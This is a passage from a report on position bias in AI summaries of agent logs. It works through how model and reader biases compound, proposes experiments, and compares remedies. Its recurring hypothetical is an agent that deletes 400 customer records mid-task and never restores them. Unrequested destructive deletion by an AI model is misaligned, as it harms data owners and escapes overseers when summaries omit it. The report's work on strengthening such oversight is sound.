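| Chance of inclusion | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
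| Reader's weight for the place | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Final weight | 1.17 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.17 |

With the model's bias alone, the favourable items total 3.2 and the unfavourable ones 1.0, so the balance rises to 2.2/4.2, or 0.52. Also applying the reader's weights changes the totals to 3.74 and 0.70 and raises the balance to 3.04/4.44, or 0.69. If the summary had included everything, the reader's bias alone would have produced a balance of 0.53.

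The two biases multiply. Item 1 is 1.8 times as likely as item 3 to appear in the summary, and the reader gives its position there about 1.9 times as much weight, so it has about 3.3 times the influence.

If the summary instead puts items 3 and 4 first and keeps the rest in order, their final weights rise to 0.65 and 0.50, while those of items 1 and 2 fall to 0.63 and 0.49. The balance is then 1.84/4.14, or 0.44. The reader's bias now offsets part of the model's, but the impression is still more favourable than the record justifies.

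All these figures are ratios of expected totals across many summaries, and individual summaries vary a great deal. If the model includes or omits each item independently, a quarter of its summaries contain neither unfavourable item and have a balance of 1. With the model's bias alone, the individual balances average 0.55, while the ratio of expected totals is 0.52. The example also gives each place a fixed weight, although in a real summary later items move up when one is omitted. It ignores wording too, and a vague description can weaken an item that the summary includes.

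The biases in the example are large compared with the gaps of a few percentage points in many tests of newer models. If the chance of inclusion instead fell only from 0.80 at the ends to 0.75 in the middle, and the reader's weight from 1.1 to 0.9, the model's bias alone would raise the balance to 0.35, the reader's alone to 0.40, and the two together to 0.42. Most of the distortion would then come from the reader.

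### Which combinations compound

The outcome depends on which positions the model and the reader favour and on where the unfavourable items are. In the next table, the chance that a model favouring the start includes an item falls evenly from 0.9 for the first item to 0.5 for the last. For a model favouring the end, it rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.9. A reader who favours the end gives items weights that rise evenly from 0.7 to 1.3. The biases towards both ends are the same as before. Every summary keeps the order of the record. Two of the six items are always unfavourable, so the fair balance is 0.33 throughout.

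| Model favours | Reader favours | Balance if items 1 and 2 are unfavourable | If items 3 and 4 are | If items 5 and 6 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | Both ends | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Both ends | End | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| End | End | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Start | End | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

When the model and the reader both favour the end, early problems lose much of their influence and late ones gain much more. When the model favours the start and the reader favours the end, the two biases nearly cancel, but only because their slopes are almost equal and opposite. If the model's bias were milder, the reader's would outweigh it. The first row also shows that shared biases can make work look worse than it is if the problems lie at the ends of the record.

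The two biases can compound even if they have different shapes. Taking logarithms turns the product of the weights into a sum, so across the items:

variance of log final weight = variance of log inclusion chance + variance of log place weight + 2 × covariance of the two

If the biases are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and the final weights are more uneven than they would be with either bias alone. The reader's bias makes the weights more even only if the covariance is negative and larger in size than half the variance of the reader's log weights. In practice, the items the model tends to neglect must end up in the places the reader favours.

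The most realistic row depends partly on whether models keep the order of the source. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attention Flows* by having nine models summarise 150 novels averaging about 147,000 tokens. They used another model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described, and compared the results with Wikipedia's human-written plot summaries. Their measure of order is 1 when the sentences follow the chapters perfectly and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The human summaries scored 0.70, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73.

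Those scores include summaries the models wrote from memory, given only a title and author. When the models had the full text, only two small ones consistently followed the story less closely than people did. So an item's place in a story largely determines its place in the summary. Summaries of logs may differ, especially if they follow a template.

The models also leaned towards the end of the novels. On a scale from 0 for the first chapter to 1 for the last, the average position the summaries drew on was 0.54 for people and 0.57 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lean was stronger when the models had the full text, and it grew with model size. GPT-5.4's lean did not come from leaving out more of the book, since it skipped 17% of chapters and people skipped 22%. However, Ma found that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the first of three news articles.

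If summaries of agents' logs resemble summaries of novels, the third row of the table is the best guide. The tests that the database agent passed in the evening would get more space in the summary, and many readers would give them more weight because they came last. Those readers would also rely most on the end of a long summary, where unsupported statements are most common.

The effect on the deletion at step 1,500 is less clear. The worked example's least certain assumption is its U-shaped reader, who gives the middle less weight than the ends. Most experiments on judgement compare evidence that comes first with evidence that comes last, so they are little help in predicting how readers weigh a line halfway down a page, and the familiar human U-shape comes from experiments on recall. A reader who favours only the end gives the middle about average weight, so in the second row the balance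 with unfavourable items in the middle is 0.52, the same as with the model's bias alone.

The deletion may not even get its own sentence. GPT-5.4's average sentence about a novel covered 2.7 chapters, compared with 2.0 for people. If a sentence combined the deletion with several hours of routine data cleaning, a reader would find it hard to weigh the deletion separately, wherever the sentence appeared.

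### Summaries that put the most important items first

When a model arranges a summary by importance, its ranking affects both whether an item appears and where. Underrating an item can therefore make it more likely to be left out and, if it is included, put it where the overseer gives it less weight.

If the model recognises the deletion as serious, the deletion has a 0.9 chance of appearing in the summary and goes first, where a reader prone to primacy gives it a weight of 1.3. Multiplying the two gives a final weight of 1.17. If the model mistakes the deletion for routine cleaning, its chance of appearing is 0.5 and it goes last, where the same reader gives it a weight of 0.7. The final weight is then 0.35, less than a third as much.

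A reader with a recency bias would give the deletion nearly the same final weight in both cases, 0.63 and 0.65. This limits both the harm from a bad ranking and the benefit of a good one.

Position bias can still enter through the ranking. If a model makes less use of the middle of a log, it may rank events from that part as less important and place them lower in an importance-first summary. This bias is also harder to see, because a reviewer might notice a chronological summary jumping from step 900 to step 2,300, but a list ordered by importance doesn't show such a gap.

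Primacy in judgement seems less common than recency. But a reviewer can depend on the model's ranking without any bias in judgement, because someone who stops reading halfway down the page gives no weight to anything below that point.

### When the summary includes a verdict

When a summary contains an overall assessment, such as "low risk", as well as a list of events, the model's own order effect can reach the reader directly. Bessis and colleagues measured this effect by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the six cases from the Polish experiment with judges and lawyers. Under the standard instructions, each model produced 720 final ratings of guilt on the same 1-to-10 scale, some after a halfway rating.

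| | Effect of order, single rating | Change after a halfway rating, exonerating part last | Change after a halfway rating, incriminating part last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | +0.70 | +1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | −0.04 | +0.33 |

The first column shows how much higher the average rating was when the incriminating part came last. People and both models gave more weight to later evidence. If a model writes a verdict on a record and summarises the evidence in the order it appeared in the record, the model and the reader are likely to err in the same direction, and the verdict would seem to confirm the reader's impression. But GPT-5.2's order effect was about a quarter of the human one, so a reader who relied partly on its verdict might be less influenced by order than one who judged alone.

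Asking for a halfway rating can produce either result, depending on which part comes last. When the incriminating part came last, a halfway rating raised the final ratings of both people and GPT-4o, so the two shifts would compound. When the exonerating part came last, the halfway rating lowered people's final ratings but raised GPT-4o's, so the shifts would partly offset each other.

These are inferences, because nobody in the study read the models' ratings before judging a case. The models also rated short, simplified cases without first summarising a long record. Reversing the order of the evidence also changed its position in the prompt, and Bessis and colleagues point out that their design can't separate the two.

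If many people rely on one system, its consistent biases could spread across many decisions. The same concern applies to two reviewers who check the same job. If one is prone to primacy and the other to recency, their errors may partly average out. But if both read the same summary, neither will know about an event it leaves out.

### Why order cannot restore a missing item

An item that the summary omits has a final weight of zero in any order. An average can hide this when readers who are too alarmed offset readers who don't know about the problem. In the six-item example, suppose the summary puts the unfavourable items first and last, where the reader gives most weight. The average balance falls to 0.36, close to the fair value of 0.33. Yet a quarter of the summaries omit both unfavourable items and have a balance of 1, while a reader whose summary contains all six items arrives at 0.13.

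When summaries often omit a serious event, reordering them can only help so much. Suppose half of all summaries mention the deletion. Reviewers who read about the deletion reject the work 80% of the time if it appears halfway down the page and 95% of the time if it appears at the top. Reviewers whose summaries omit it never reject the work. Moving the deletion to the top raises the overall rejection rate from 40% to 48%. Leaving it halfway down but including it in 90% of summaries raises the rate to 72%.

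When a summary doesn't mention an event, a reader can only estimate the probability that it happened. Suppose agents delete records in 10% of jobs, and summaries never report a deletion that didn't happen. If summaries mention 90% of deletions, a job whose summary mentions none still has a 1.1% chance of containing one. If they mention only 50%, the chance is 5.3%. A reviewer who knew how often summaries mention deletions could decide how often to open the log, but would not know which logs contained an unmentioned deletion.

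Reviewers may be slow to learn that rate. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed by task. As participants saw its results, their beliefs about its accuracy changed at roughly half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. They also carried beliefs over from one task to the next, even though the accuracy had changed. Reviewers would probably learn even more slowly, because they seldom find out what a summary omitted.

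A one-sided page may also seem complete. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants felt they had enough information, judging by their written comments, for 89% of products when the summary and the reviews agreed and for 81% when they conflicted. Some who had seen only positive reviews asked for negative ones, so readers can notice that a page is one-sided. But a summary that omits the deletion and reports only successful steps contains no conflict to prompt a reader to ask what is missing.

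### An experiment that varies both places

To measure both effects together, researchers would need to vary an event's place in the record and its place in the summary independently. They could insert one serious, self-contained event either near the start or in the middle of realistic records. A model would summarise each version several hundred times. If a summary mentioned the event, the researchers would move that sentence to the top or the middle. Each reader would see a different summary, because the quirks of a single text might affect the result, and would give one judgement, such as the probability that the work deserves rejection.

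The weights from the worked example give a prediction for each of the four combinations, or cells.

| Place in the record | Top of the summary | Middle of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Middle | 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

A summary that keeps the order of the record produces the top-left and bottom-right cells, so the difference between those cells is the total effect of position in such a summary. The other two cells show how much of that effect a different order could remove. Summaries that omit the event must stay in the analysis, because without them the researchers would lose most of the model's effect and measure mainly the reader's.

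Two more groups would read the full record, one for each position of the event. Their judgements would show what people conclude when no model has selected the evidence, and how much the order of the record itself sways them. But a record short enough for hundreds of people to read may be too short for a model to overlook any of it. People who read long records for a living could help. If each of them worked both with and without a summary, as the eight physicians in the study by Verma and colleagues did, the comparison would need fewer people, though still far more than eight.

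The number of readers depends on what the researchers want to detect. A natural choice is the interaction, which measures whether an event's place in the summary matters more when the event comes from one part of the record than from another:

interaction = (start, top − start, middle) − (middle, top − middle, middle)

Here the first word in each pair is the place in the record and the second is the place in the summary. If judgements have a standard deviation of σ and each cell has n readers, the variance of the interaction is 4σ²/n. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the interaction must be about 2.8 times its standard error. This gives:

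n = 4 × σ² × 2.8² / interaction²

On a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 and an interaction of 0.10, n is 4 × 0.0625 × 7.84 / 0.01, or 196, so the experiment would need about 200 readers in each of the four cells, or 800 in total. Two full-record groups of the same size would bring the total to 1,200. By comparison, Wang and colleagues calculated that they needed 277 people to detect a medium-sized effect with the same power.

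The assumed standard deviation may be too low. The human ratings that Bessis and colleagues reanalysed had standard deviations of 0.31 to 0.35 of the scale's range. Variation that large would require about 300 to 380 readers per cell. Some of it comes from pooling six different cases, so an experiment with one case might need fewer readers.

The biases can also compound without any interaction. If each lowers the reader's concern by a fixed amount, the amounts add up and the interaction is zero. The interaction tests whether the effects multiply, as they do in the weighting model. In that model, the interaction is 0.24 (1.17 − 0.63 − 0.65 + 0.35) times the shift in judgement that the event causes at a weight of 1, so it reaches 0.10 only if that shift is about 0.42. Few events in a log would be that strong, though the deletion might be, since it raised the probability that the work deserved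 rejection from 10% to 57% in the earlier Bayes' rule calculation.

With the milder biases described above, the same event would produce an interaction of only 0.004, and detecting it would take more than 100,000 readers per cell. The top-left and bottom-right cells would still differ by about 0.09, which researchers could detect with about 130 readers in each. That comparison would also be more useful to an organisation that uses chronological summaries.

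## Producing summaries that cover the whole record

To make summaries cover the middle of a record, an organisation can change what the model reads, the instructions it gets or the model itself. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on models from 2024 or earlier, and several of these methods made the summaries worse.

### Summarising in segments

The most direct method is to reserve space in the summary for the middle of the record. In the version that Alessa and colleagues tested, a program splits the text into three equal parts and the model summarises each part without seeing the others. The middle part gets 34% of the planned length and the other two get 33% each. The program then joins the three summaries. The model reads each part only once, so this takes little more computation than a single summary.

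This was one of 18 methods in the study, 15 for summaries and three for fact-checking. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B on product reviews. Similarity measures how close the summary is in meaning to a part of the review. The last column gives the primacy score, which is the share of summaries that lean clearly towards the first third of the review rather than the middle.

| Method | Similarity to first third | Similarity to middle third | Primacy score |
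|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.855 | 0.837 | 7.0% |
| Three partial summaries, joined | 0.925 | 0.904 | 15.1% |
| Three partial summaries, rewritten as one | 0.890 | 0.871 | 15.4% |
| Instruction to be unbiased and not omit the middle | 0.909 | 0.881 | 22.9% |
| Describe each part, then summarise | 0.909 | 0.881 | 22.6% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 0.899 | 0.888 | 11.5% |

Joining three partial summaries produced the result most similar to every part of the review, but it also doubled the primacy score. Similarity to the middle rose by 0.067, but similarity to the beginning rose by 0.070, and the middle was still less well represented than the beginning. Alessa and colleagues conclude that the method shows promise against positional bias, which fits their similarity figures but not their primacy score. Across all 15 methods, three models and two collections of texts, that score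 fell in only one of 90 tests. In that test, a method that adjusts the randomness of the model's word choice lowered Phi-3-mini's score on product reviews, which had the least room to improve, from 5.4% to 4.2%.

Splitting the source into segments may not explain all of the increase in similarity. A plain instruction, without splitting, achieved about two-thirds of the gain for the middle. Longer summaries would also increase similarity, since they have room for more of the source. Similarity in meaning also doesn't show whether a summary contains a particular fact, such as a deletion.

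Giving each part of a record equal space in the summary works poorly when the important events are unevenly spread. Suppose a log contains twelve events worth reporting, two in the first third, eight in the middle and two in the last, and the summary has room for twelve. With four places for each third, the summary can report only eight of them and fills the other four places with trivia. A model that gave five places to each end and two to the middle would report only six. But if the important events were split five, two and five, equal space would capture ten and the biased model all twelve. Segmenting therefore helps most when the important parts of a record could be anywhere, and can do harm when authors already put them at the ends, as in the computer graphics papers described earlier.

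Splitting a record also separates events that explain each other. In the database agent's log, the instructions are in the first third, the deletion at step 1,500 is in the second, and any later warning about missing customers is in the last. The middle third alone doesn't show whether the instructions allowed deletions, so a model summarizing it can't report that. Nor can a model explain the missing customers from the last third alone. Including the original instructions with every segment would easily solve the first problem. The second requires another step to compare the partial summaries, and that step can only connect events the summaries mention.

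The number of segments also affects where a step falls. With three equal segments, step 1,500 of 3,000 is still in the exact middle of what the model reads, although that segment is only a third as long as the full record. With four, it falls on a boundary. An organisation could split the record twice, with different boundaries, so that no step is in the middle of a segment both times. That would double the amount the model has to read, and no study described here has tested it.

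### Merging and updating summaries

Very long records need more than one round of summarising. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A program cuts the record into chunks and the model summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries up to a length limit and the model summarises the joined text. These last two steps repeat until one summary remains. The court records in the paper averaged 156,000 tokens, so chunks of 8,000 tokens would produce about 20 first-level summaries.

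If an important event has a 90% chance of surviving each round of summarizing, it has a 73% chance of surviving three rounds. Errors can also grow, because a model that merges summaries normally can't check them against the source. An ambiguous phrase such as "resolved 400 incomplete records" in the first round might become "repaired 400 records" in the second.

Wan and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4o, merging the summaries either two at a time or all at once. They also tested incremental updating, in which the model summarises the first document and then revises the summary after reading each further document. Merging and incremental updating both produced less faithful summaries than an ordinary prompt on all five collections of texts.

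Incremental updating also replaced one position bias with another. The model tended either to keep its existing summary, which favored the first document, or to rewrite it around the latest one. On three collections, some positions had no faithfulness score, apparently because no summary sentence came from the documents in those positions. A system that keeps a running summary while an agent works could have the same weakness. Adding a new entry for each stretch of work, without revising earlier entries, would prevent later events from displacing the deletion, but the summary would keep growing.

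These results concern faithfulness, so they don't rule out better coverage. The scoring may also have underrated merged summaries, because it compared each sentence with one document at a time. A true sentence that combined facts from two documents could score poorly against both.

Giving the model access to the source during merging seems to help. Ou and Lapata tested several ways of doing this with two Llama 3.1 models on court records and novels. In the version that most often scored highest, a separate program picks key sentences from each chunk, and the model uses them as evidence when it merges the summaries. Replacing the summaries with source passages raised one measure of factual support by about 10 points on novels in the smaller model's best cases. But that measure compares the result with the source, so text built from source passages tends to score higher on it. Ou and Lapata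 found that the intermediate summaries were still important for comprehensive coverage.

This method mainly protects against distortion, not omission. In each later round, the program chooses from passages it kept in the previous round. If neither the first summary nor the first set of passages includes the deletion, no later round can recover it.

### Telling the model where to look

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Wan and colleagues added an instruction to pay special attention to the documents at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the input. They report that the top and bottom instructions made summaries more faithful to the documents in those positions. The middle instruction was less reliable, and beat the ordinary prompt for middle documents on two of the five collections. Of the three instructions, the top one worked best for middle documents in a collection of medical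 papers, and the bottom one worked best for them in a collection of news articles. GPT-4o evidently responded to the instructions, but did not always focus on the part they named.

Alessa and colleagues told the model to "be mindful not to introduce any framing bias or omit the middle". As the table shows, this brought summaries closer to the middle of the reviews but even closer to the beginning, and the primacy score was the highest of the 15 methods in that test. Neither study used extensively tuned prompts or a current model, so a better prompt may exist. But an organisation shouldn't assume that adding a sentence about the middle has fixed the problem.

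An instruction to cover "the middle" of a long record is vague. A model may be unable to locate the middle, and the part it covers poorly can shift as the record grows. An instruction to report every deletion, failed step and departure from the task instructions avoids this problem because it specifies content rather than position.

### Training on shuffled documents

A model trained on documents whose important parts could be anywhere should be less likely to favour the beginning and end. Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, using summaries that answer a question and quote supporting passages. They used a language model to generate 2,352 documents made of separate sections, with matching questions, summaries and evidence. They then trained two versions of each of five open-weight models,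 one on documents in their natural order and one on documents with the sections shuffled.

Before training, all the models took too little of their evidence from the middle, although the relevant material was spread fairly evenly in three of the four test collections. Training on ordered documents made the models quote more evidence but didn't reduce the bias much. Training on shuffled documents could reduce the bias, most clearly for two of the Llama models, but it usually made the quotations worse. The table gives the share of quoted passages that appeared word for word in the source.

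| Model | No extra training | Ordered documents | Shuffled documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% | 53% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 78% | 55% |
| Mistral Nemo | 5% | 82% | 72% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6% | 34% | 29% |

Citations were also usually better after ordered training than after shuffled training. On short stories, Llama 3.1 8B's citations scored 17 out of 100 before training, 35 after ordered training and 29 after shuffled training. The score combines how relevant the cited passages are with how many sentences have citations. Mixtral's citations, however, were better after shuffled training on three of the four collections. The overall quality of the summaries was similar with either kind of training.

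A quotation from the middle of a log can lead an overseer to a step they might otherwise never see, but a misquoted passage is hard to find with a search. Misquotations are still easier to detect than missing events, because a program can check whether each quotation appears in the record. If the system can reject or repair bad quotations, the shuffled version may be the better choice.

This method requires access to the model's weights, or a provider willing to do the training. Shuffling may also suit logs less well than the generated documents, since it could teach the model to ignore the order of entries, which carries meaning in a log. The tests gave the model a question to answer, so they don't show whether it would detect an unexpected event.

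Another method, from *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026), changes the model without retraining it. It makes distant tokens seem closer by dividing their positions by a factor that differs between layers. A search over 200 examples finds suitable factors in a few hours, and the adjusted model runs as fast as before. With 20 documents per question, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 69.2% when the answer was in the middle and stayed almost the same when it was at the start. Its overall score for summaries of government reports rose from 24.8 to 27.6, but that score doesn't separately measure how well the summaries covered the middle of each report.

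### Summarising the record in several orders

If position affects what a model reports, another remedy is to summarise the record several times, so that each part appears in every position. Ma's experiment shows how this works for three news articles, which have six possible orders. An organisation could summarise the articles in each order and merge the six summaries, so that each article has the advantage of coming first in two of them.

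The number of orders grows quickly, from six for three documents to 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Rotation, which Xu and colleagues used for their video clips, needs only as many orders as there are items. With five witness statements, the second version would start with statement 2 and end with statement 1, and five versions would put every statement in every position once. Each statement would still usually follow the same neighbour, so rotation doesn't remove every effect of order.

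The merging step is the weak point. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the documents in every order and then combine the summaries, and the result was less faithful than a single summary from an ordinary prompt. The alternative methods in their study, including this one, cost about $97 in total, compared with $15 for ordinary summaries. Keeping every fact that appears in any version would avoid selecting facts again during the merge, but it would also keep every minor detail that only one version mentioned, and a person or model would then have to choose what to cut.

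There may also be little position bias to remove. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found minimal effects of input position in news summaries by eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its measures of position effects relied on overlapping words, so they could miss a change in framing like the one Ma observed. Still, the result is a reason to test a system for position bias before paying for several runs.

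This method suits independent documents, such as customer reviews, unrelated jobs or statements from witnesses who hadn't heard one another, but not a chronological log, where the order of events is evidence. Even with time stamps, the model would have to reconstruct the sequence, and a line such as "retrying the previous command" would make no sense in its new place. Order also matters within a single product review. When Alessa and colleagues shuffled the sentences of reviews, the share of summaries whose tone differed from the original rose from 14.5% to 21.2%.

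A log can sometimes be divided into independent jobs, and an organisation could rotate their order while keeping the steps within each job in sequence. The database migration would still be a single block, so rotation wouldn't make a deletion in the middle of it more prominent.

### Reasoning and asking questions first

The evidence that reasoning reduces position bias comes from question answering, not summarising. On multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap between the best and worst answer positions from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B, but GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points. Full reasoning modes are slower and more expensive.

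The few results on summaries are less encouraging. Asking Llama-3-8B to describe the beginning, middle and end of a review before summarising it raised the primacy score from 7.0% to 22.6%. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a reasoning model in Xu and colleagues' video study, covered the middle clips less well than the outer ones in five of six tests with four clips. Both models are small, so a current reasoning model may do better.

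Another approach turns part of the summarising task into question answering. In *QA-prompting*, Sinha (2025) had models answer one to five questions about a text and then summarise it in the same reply. The questions came from a list of ten, which included what the key points are and what conclusions the text mentions. For each subject area, Sinha chose the questions whose answers shared the most words with human summaries.

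Compared with a prompt that gave only worked examples, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for word overlap with human summaries from 26.3 to 34.1. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 21.9 to 26.9, but its score for similarity in meaning fell from 85.9 to 80.4. Sinha presents the method as a remedy for position bias, but these are overall scores, so they don't show which parts of the text the improvement came from.

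For oversight, the questions could be more specific, such as whether the agent deleted or overwrote anything, which steps failed and what it did next, and whether it did anything the instructions didn't cover. These questions would turn part of the job into the kind of search that recent models usually handle well. This approach combines two findings and is promising, but it hasn't been tested on agents' logs. It would miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, so the model still needs to write a general summary.

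### Checking a summariser with a moved item

These results don't show how an organisation's own summariser handles its own records. The organisation can find out by running a smaller version of the test proposed earlier, which needs to cover only one system and one type of record. The test places a known item at different positions in a record and counts how often the summary reports it.

1. Choose about 100 past records of the usual length and type, and a self-contained item that every reviewer would want to know about. In a log, this could be a short job in which the agent deletes incomplete records.
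2. Make five copies of each record, with the item near the start, a quarter of the way through, in the middle, three-quarters of the way through and near the end. Move any later traces of the event along with it, and adjust the times.
3. Summarise all 500 copies with the model, prompt and settings in daily use, without mentioning the item.
4. Mark each summary as reporting the item clearly, reporting it vaguely or omitting it. A model can do the first marking, and a person should check a sample.
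5. Plot the share of clear reports against position.

The item should be as plain as a real event. If it stands out, the summariser may report it every time and the check will show nothing. The organisation should keep the altered records away from live decisions so nobody acts on an invented deletion.

With 100 summaries per position, a reporting rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the check can detect a serious weakness but not a slight one. Using more records is much better than summarising the same few many times, because the results would then depend heavily on the quirks of those few.

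Coverage needs to be measured at every position, because comparing only the start and end can miss a drop in the middle. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, InternVL3.5-14B's score for favouring earlier or later clips was almost zero (0.07%), yet its coverage of the middle clips was 2.65 points lower than its coverage of the outer ones. The invented results below show the same problem on a larger scale.

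| Method | Start | Quarter | Middle | Three-quarters | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 92% | 84% | 70% | 83% | 91% | 84% |
| Four segments | 82% | 81% | 79% | 80% | 83% | 81% |

Using segments lowers the average reporting rate by 3 points but raises the rate at the worst position from 70% to 79%. That could be a good trade if serious events are as likely in the middle as anywhere else, but a bad one if most happen near the end. Removing position bias isn't enough by itself, since a summariser that reports the deletion half the time at every position still misses half the deletions.

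The organisation should repeat the check whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the type of record, and when a provider changes how it runs the same model. It can also use the check to compare remedies before paying for one.

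## Presenting summaries so that order matters less

Even if an organisation can't stop order from influencing its reviewers, it can keep that influence from always favouring the same side. Experimenters do this by counterbalancing, which means showing the same material in different orders to different readers. If a program randomly chooses whether each summary opens with the most worrying or the most reassuring item, order no longer biases the organisation's decisions overall.

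Randomizing the order doesn't correct the estimate for any individual person or job. Suppose a reviewer should give a job a 55% probability of deserving rejection, the company rejects anything above 60%, and order moves the reviewer's estimate up or down by 10 points. The reviewer will reject the job at 65% or approve it at 45%, depending on which order the program picked. Over many such jobs the errors in the estimates average out, but half the decisions are still wrong.

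Other methods aim to make each judgement less sensitive to order or to the summary itself. Researchers have tested two of them with AI-written text: showing readers the source first, and linking claims to their sources. The evidence for the rest comes from auditing, mock trials, medical diagnosis and forensic science.

### Two reviewers, two orders

Counterbalancing can help with a single case if two reviewers read the same items in opposite orders and the organisation averages their judgements. In Qiao and Lagnado's experiment, people who judged after every item put the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average in one order and 0.48 in the other. If two reviewers gave those answers, the average would be 0.575, and the 0.19 gap would suggest that the case may be sensitive to order.

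A gap between two readers' estimates would be only a rough warning of an order effect, because people often disagree even when they read the same page. Estimates in Qiao and Lagnado's second study varied so much that more than half of all pairs would differ by at least 0.19 even if order had no effect. A wide gap is still a good reason to look at the case again, but the organisation would need many pairs to learn how much of the disagreement comes from order.

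Averaging removes the effect of order only if the two orders push equally hard in opposite directions. If one order raises the estimate by u and the other lowers it by v, then:

average = unbiased estimate + (u − v) / 2

The two orders can shift a judgment by very different amounts. In the second experiment by Koch and colleagues, auditors who read the positive items last raised their estimate of the company's chances of survival by 0.8 points, while those who read the negative items last lowered it by 10.9. Averaging the two gives a fall of about 5 points. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the estimate should not have moved, and the whole fall would be error. But the auditors also rated the negative items as more relevant, so some of the fall may have been justified, though we can't tell how much from these two figures alone.

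Alternating between summary first and source first has a similar problem. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, a negative AI summary had much more influence when people read it before the reviews, while order hardly changed the influence of the reviews. An organisation that wants to limit the summary's influence would therefore do better to always show it second than to alternate.

Agreement between two reviewers doesn't show that the summary is complete, since neither knows what it leaves out. The organisation could have the model write a separate summary for each reviewer. This would help if the omissions vary between attempts, but much less if the model tends to miss the same part of the log every time.

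### Dates on each item

Dates preserve the order of events and can also weaken recency effects, though only under some conditions. In *"Order Effects" Revisited*, auditors read a mixture of good and bad news about a company and judged whether it would stay in business. Those who saw dated items in chronological order showed about as much recency as those who saw undated items. A third group saw dated items in an order that varied independently of the dates. These auditors took account of when things had happened, and their recency effect was significantly smaller.

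Adding times to a summary that is already chronological may achieve little, because the last item on the page is also the latest event. Times should help more when the summary uses a different order, such as the most serious items first.

Auditors who saw dated evidence also chose audit opinions that matched the trend in the events. Following the trend is reasonable for a company's finances, since the latest news is usually the best guide to the coming year, but it is less reasonable for an agent's log, because tests that pass in the evening don't restore records the agent deleted at midday. A summary can guard against this by giving an event's current status as well as its time, as in "deleted 400 customer records at step 1,500, before the first backup; not restored".

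### Both sides of an issue together

The writer can also arrange a summary by issue, with the favourable and unfavourable evidence side by side. Under "customer data", the summary of the database job would put the deletion next to the backup. Under "testing", it would put the passed tests next to the fact that no test counted the customers.

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts that this should reduce recency. Suppose there are two issues, each with one favourable item worth +0.4 and one unfavourable item worth −0.4. A reader who is fully sensitive to the evidence starts at 0.5 and updates after every item.

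| Order of the four items | Final belief | Final belief with the two kinds swapped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, favourable, unfavourable, unfavourable | 0.295 | 0.705 | 0.410 |
| Favourable, unfavourable, favourable, unfavourable | 0.391 | 0.609 | 0.218 |
| Favourable, unfavourable, unfavourable, favourable | 0.551 | 0.449 | 0.102 |

Putting both sides of each issue together roughly halves the gap, and alternating which side goes first from issue to issue halves it again. Order would make no difference with either arrangement if the reader weighed each issue before moving to the next.

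Experiments that mixed incriminating and exonerating evidence give only partial support. Among participants who gave a provisional verdict in the mock trial about theft from a safe, the conviction rate after a mixed order was about halfway between the rates for the two one-sided orders. In the researchers' first experiment, according to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, 32% convicted when the exonerating evidence came last and 40% when the order was balanced. But when Maegherman and colleagues alternated the two kinds of evidence, the last item still seemed to have extra influence. Their items were of unrelated kinds, such as a shoeprint and camera footage, so alternating them did not pair the two sides of one issue. Neither study tested that pairing directly.

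### One judgement and a second look

Asking for one judgement at the end, instead of a rating after each item, is probably the easiest change, because it only requires removing questions from a form. But it seems to work best with short material, since the auditors in Koch and colleagues' study still showed a recency effect with eight long items.

Koch and colleagues explain this with Kennedy's argument that recency comes partly from saving effort. They also cite earlier studies in which auditors showed less recency when they had to account for their judgement or document it. In their own experiment, auditors who reported thinking harder were less prone to recency, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.092) and relied on self-reports. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, which reports a meta-analysis, also concludes that accountability probably affects the size of these effects, along with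 the amount of information and how much people must rely on recall.

A second look before deciding may help more. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, found recency in junior auditors' judgements about whether a company would survive, and a simple self-review eliminated it. Auditors who reviewed their own work were also less likely to choose a report that contradicted their judgement. A reviewer of an agent's work could likewise reread the page before deciding. This takes a minute or two and needs no new software, but the study did not test it with AI summaries.

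General training has been less successful, and did not remove recency in the 1993 study *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. A specific warning might work better. According to Temple Law School, a 1968 article by Lawson found a study in which warning people about the power of first impressions had some success in reducing primacy.

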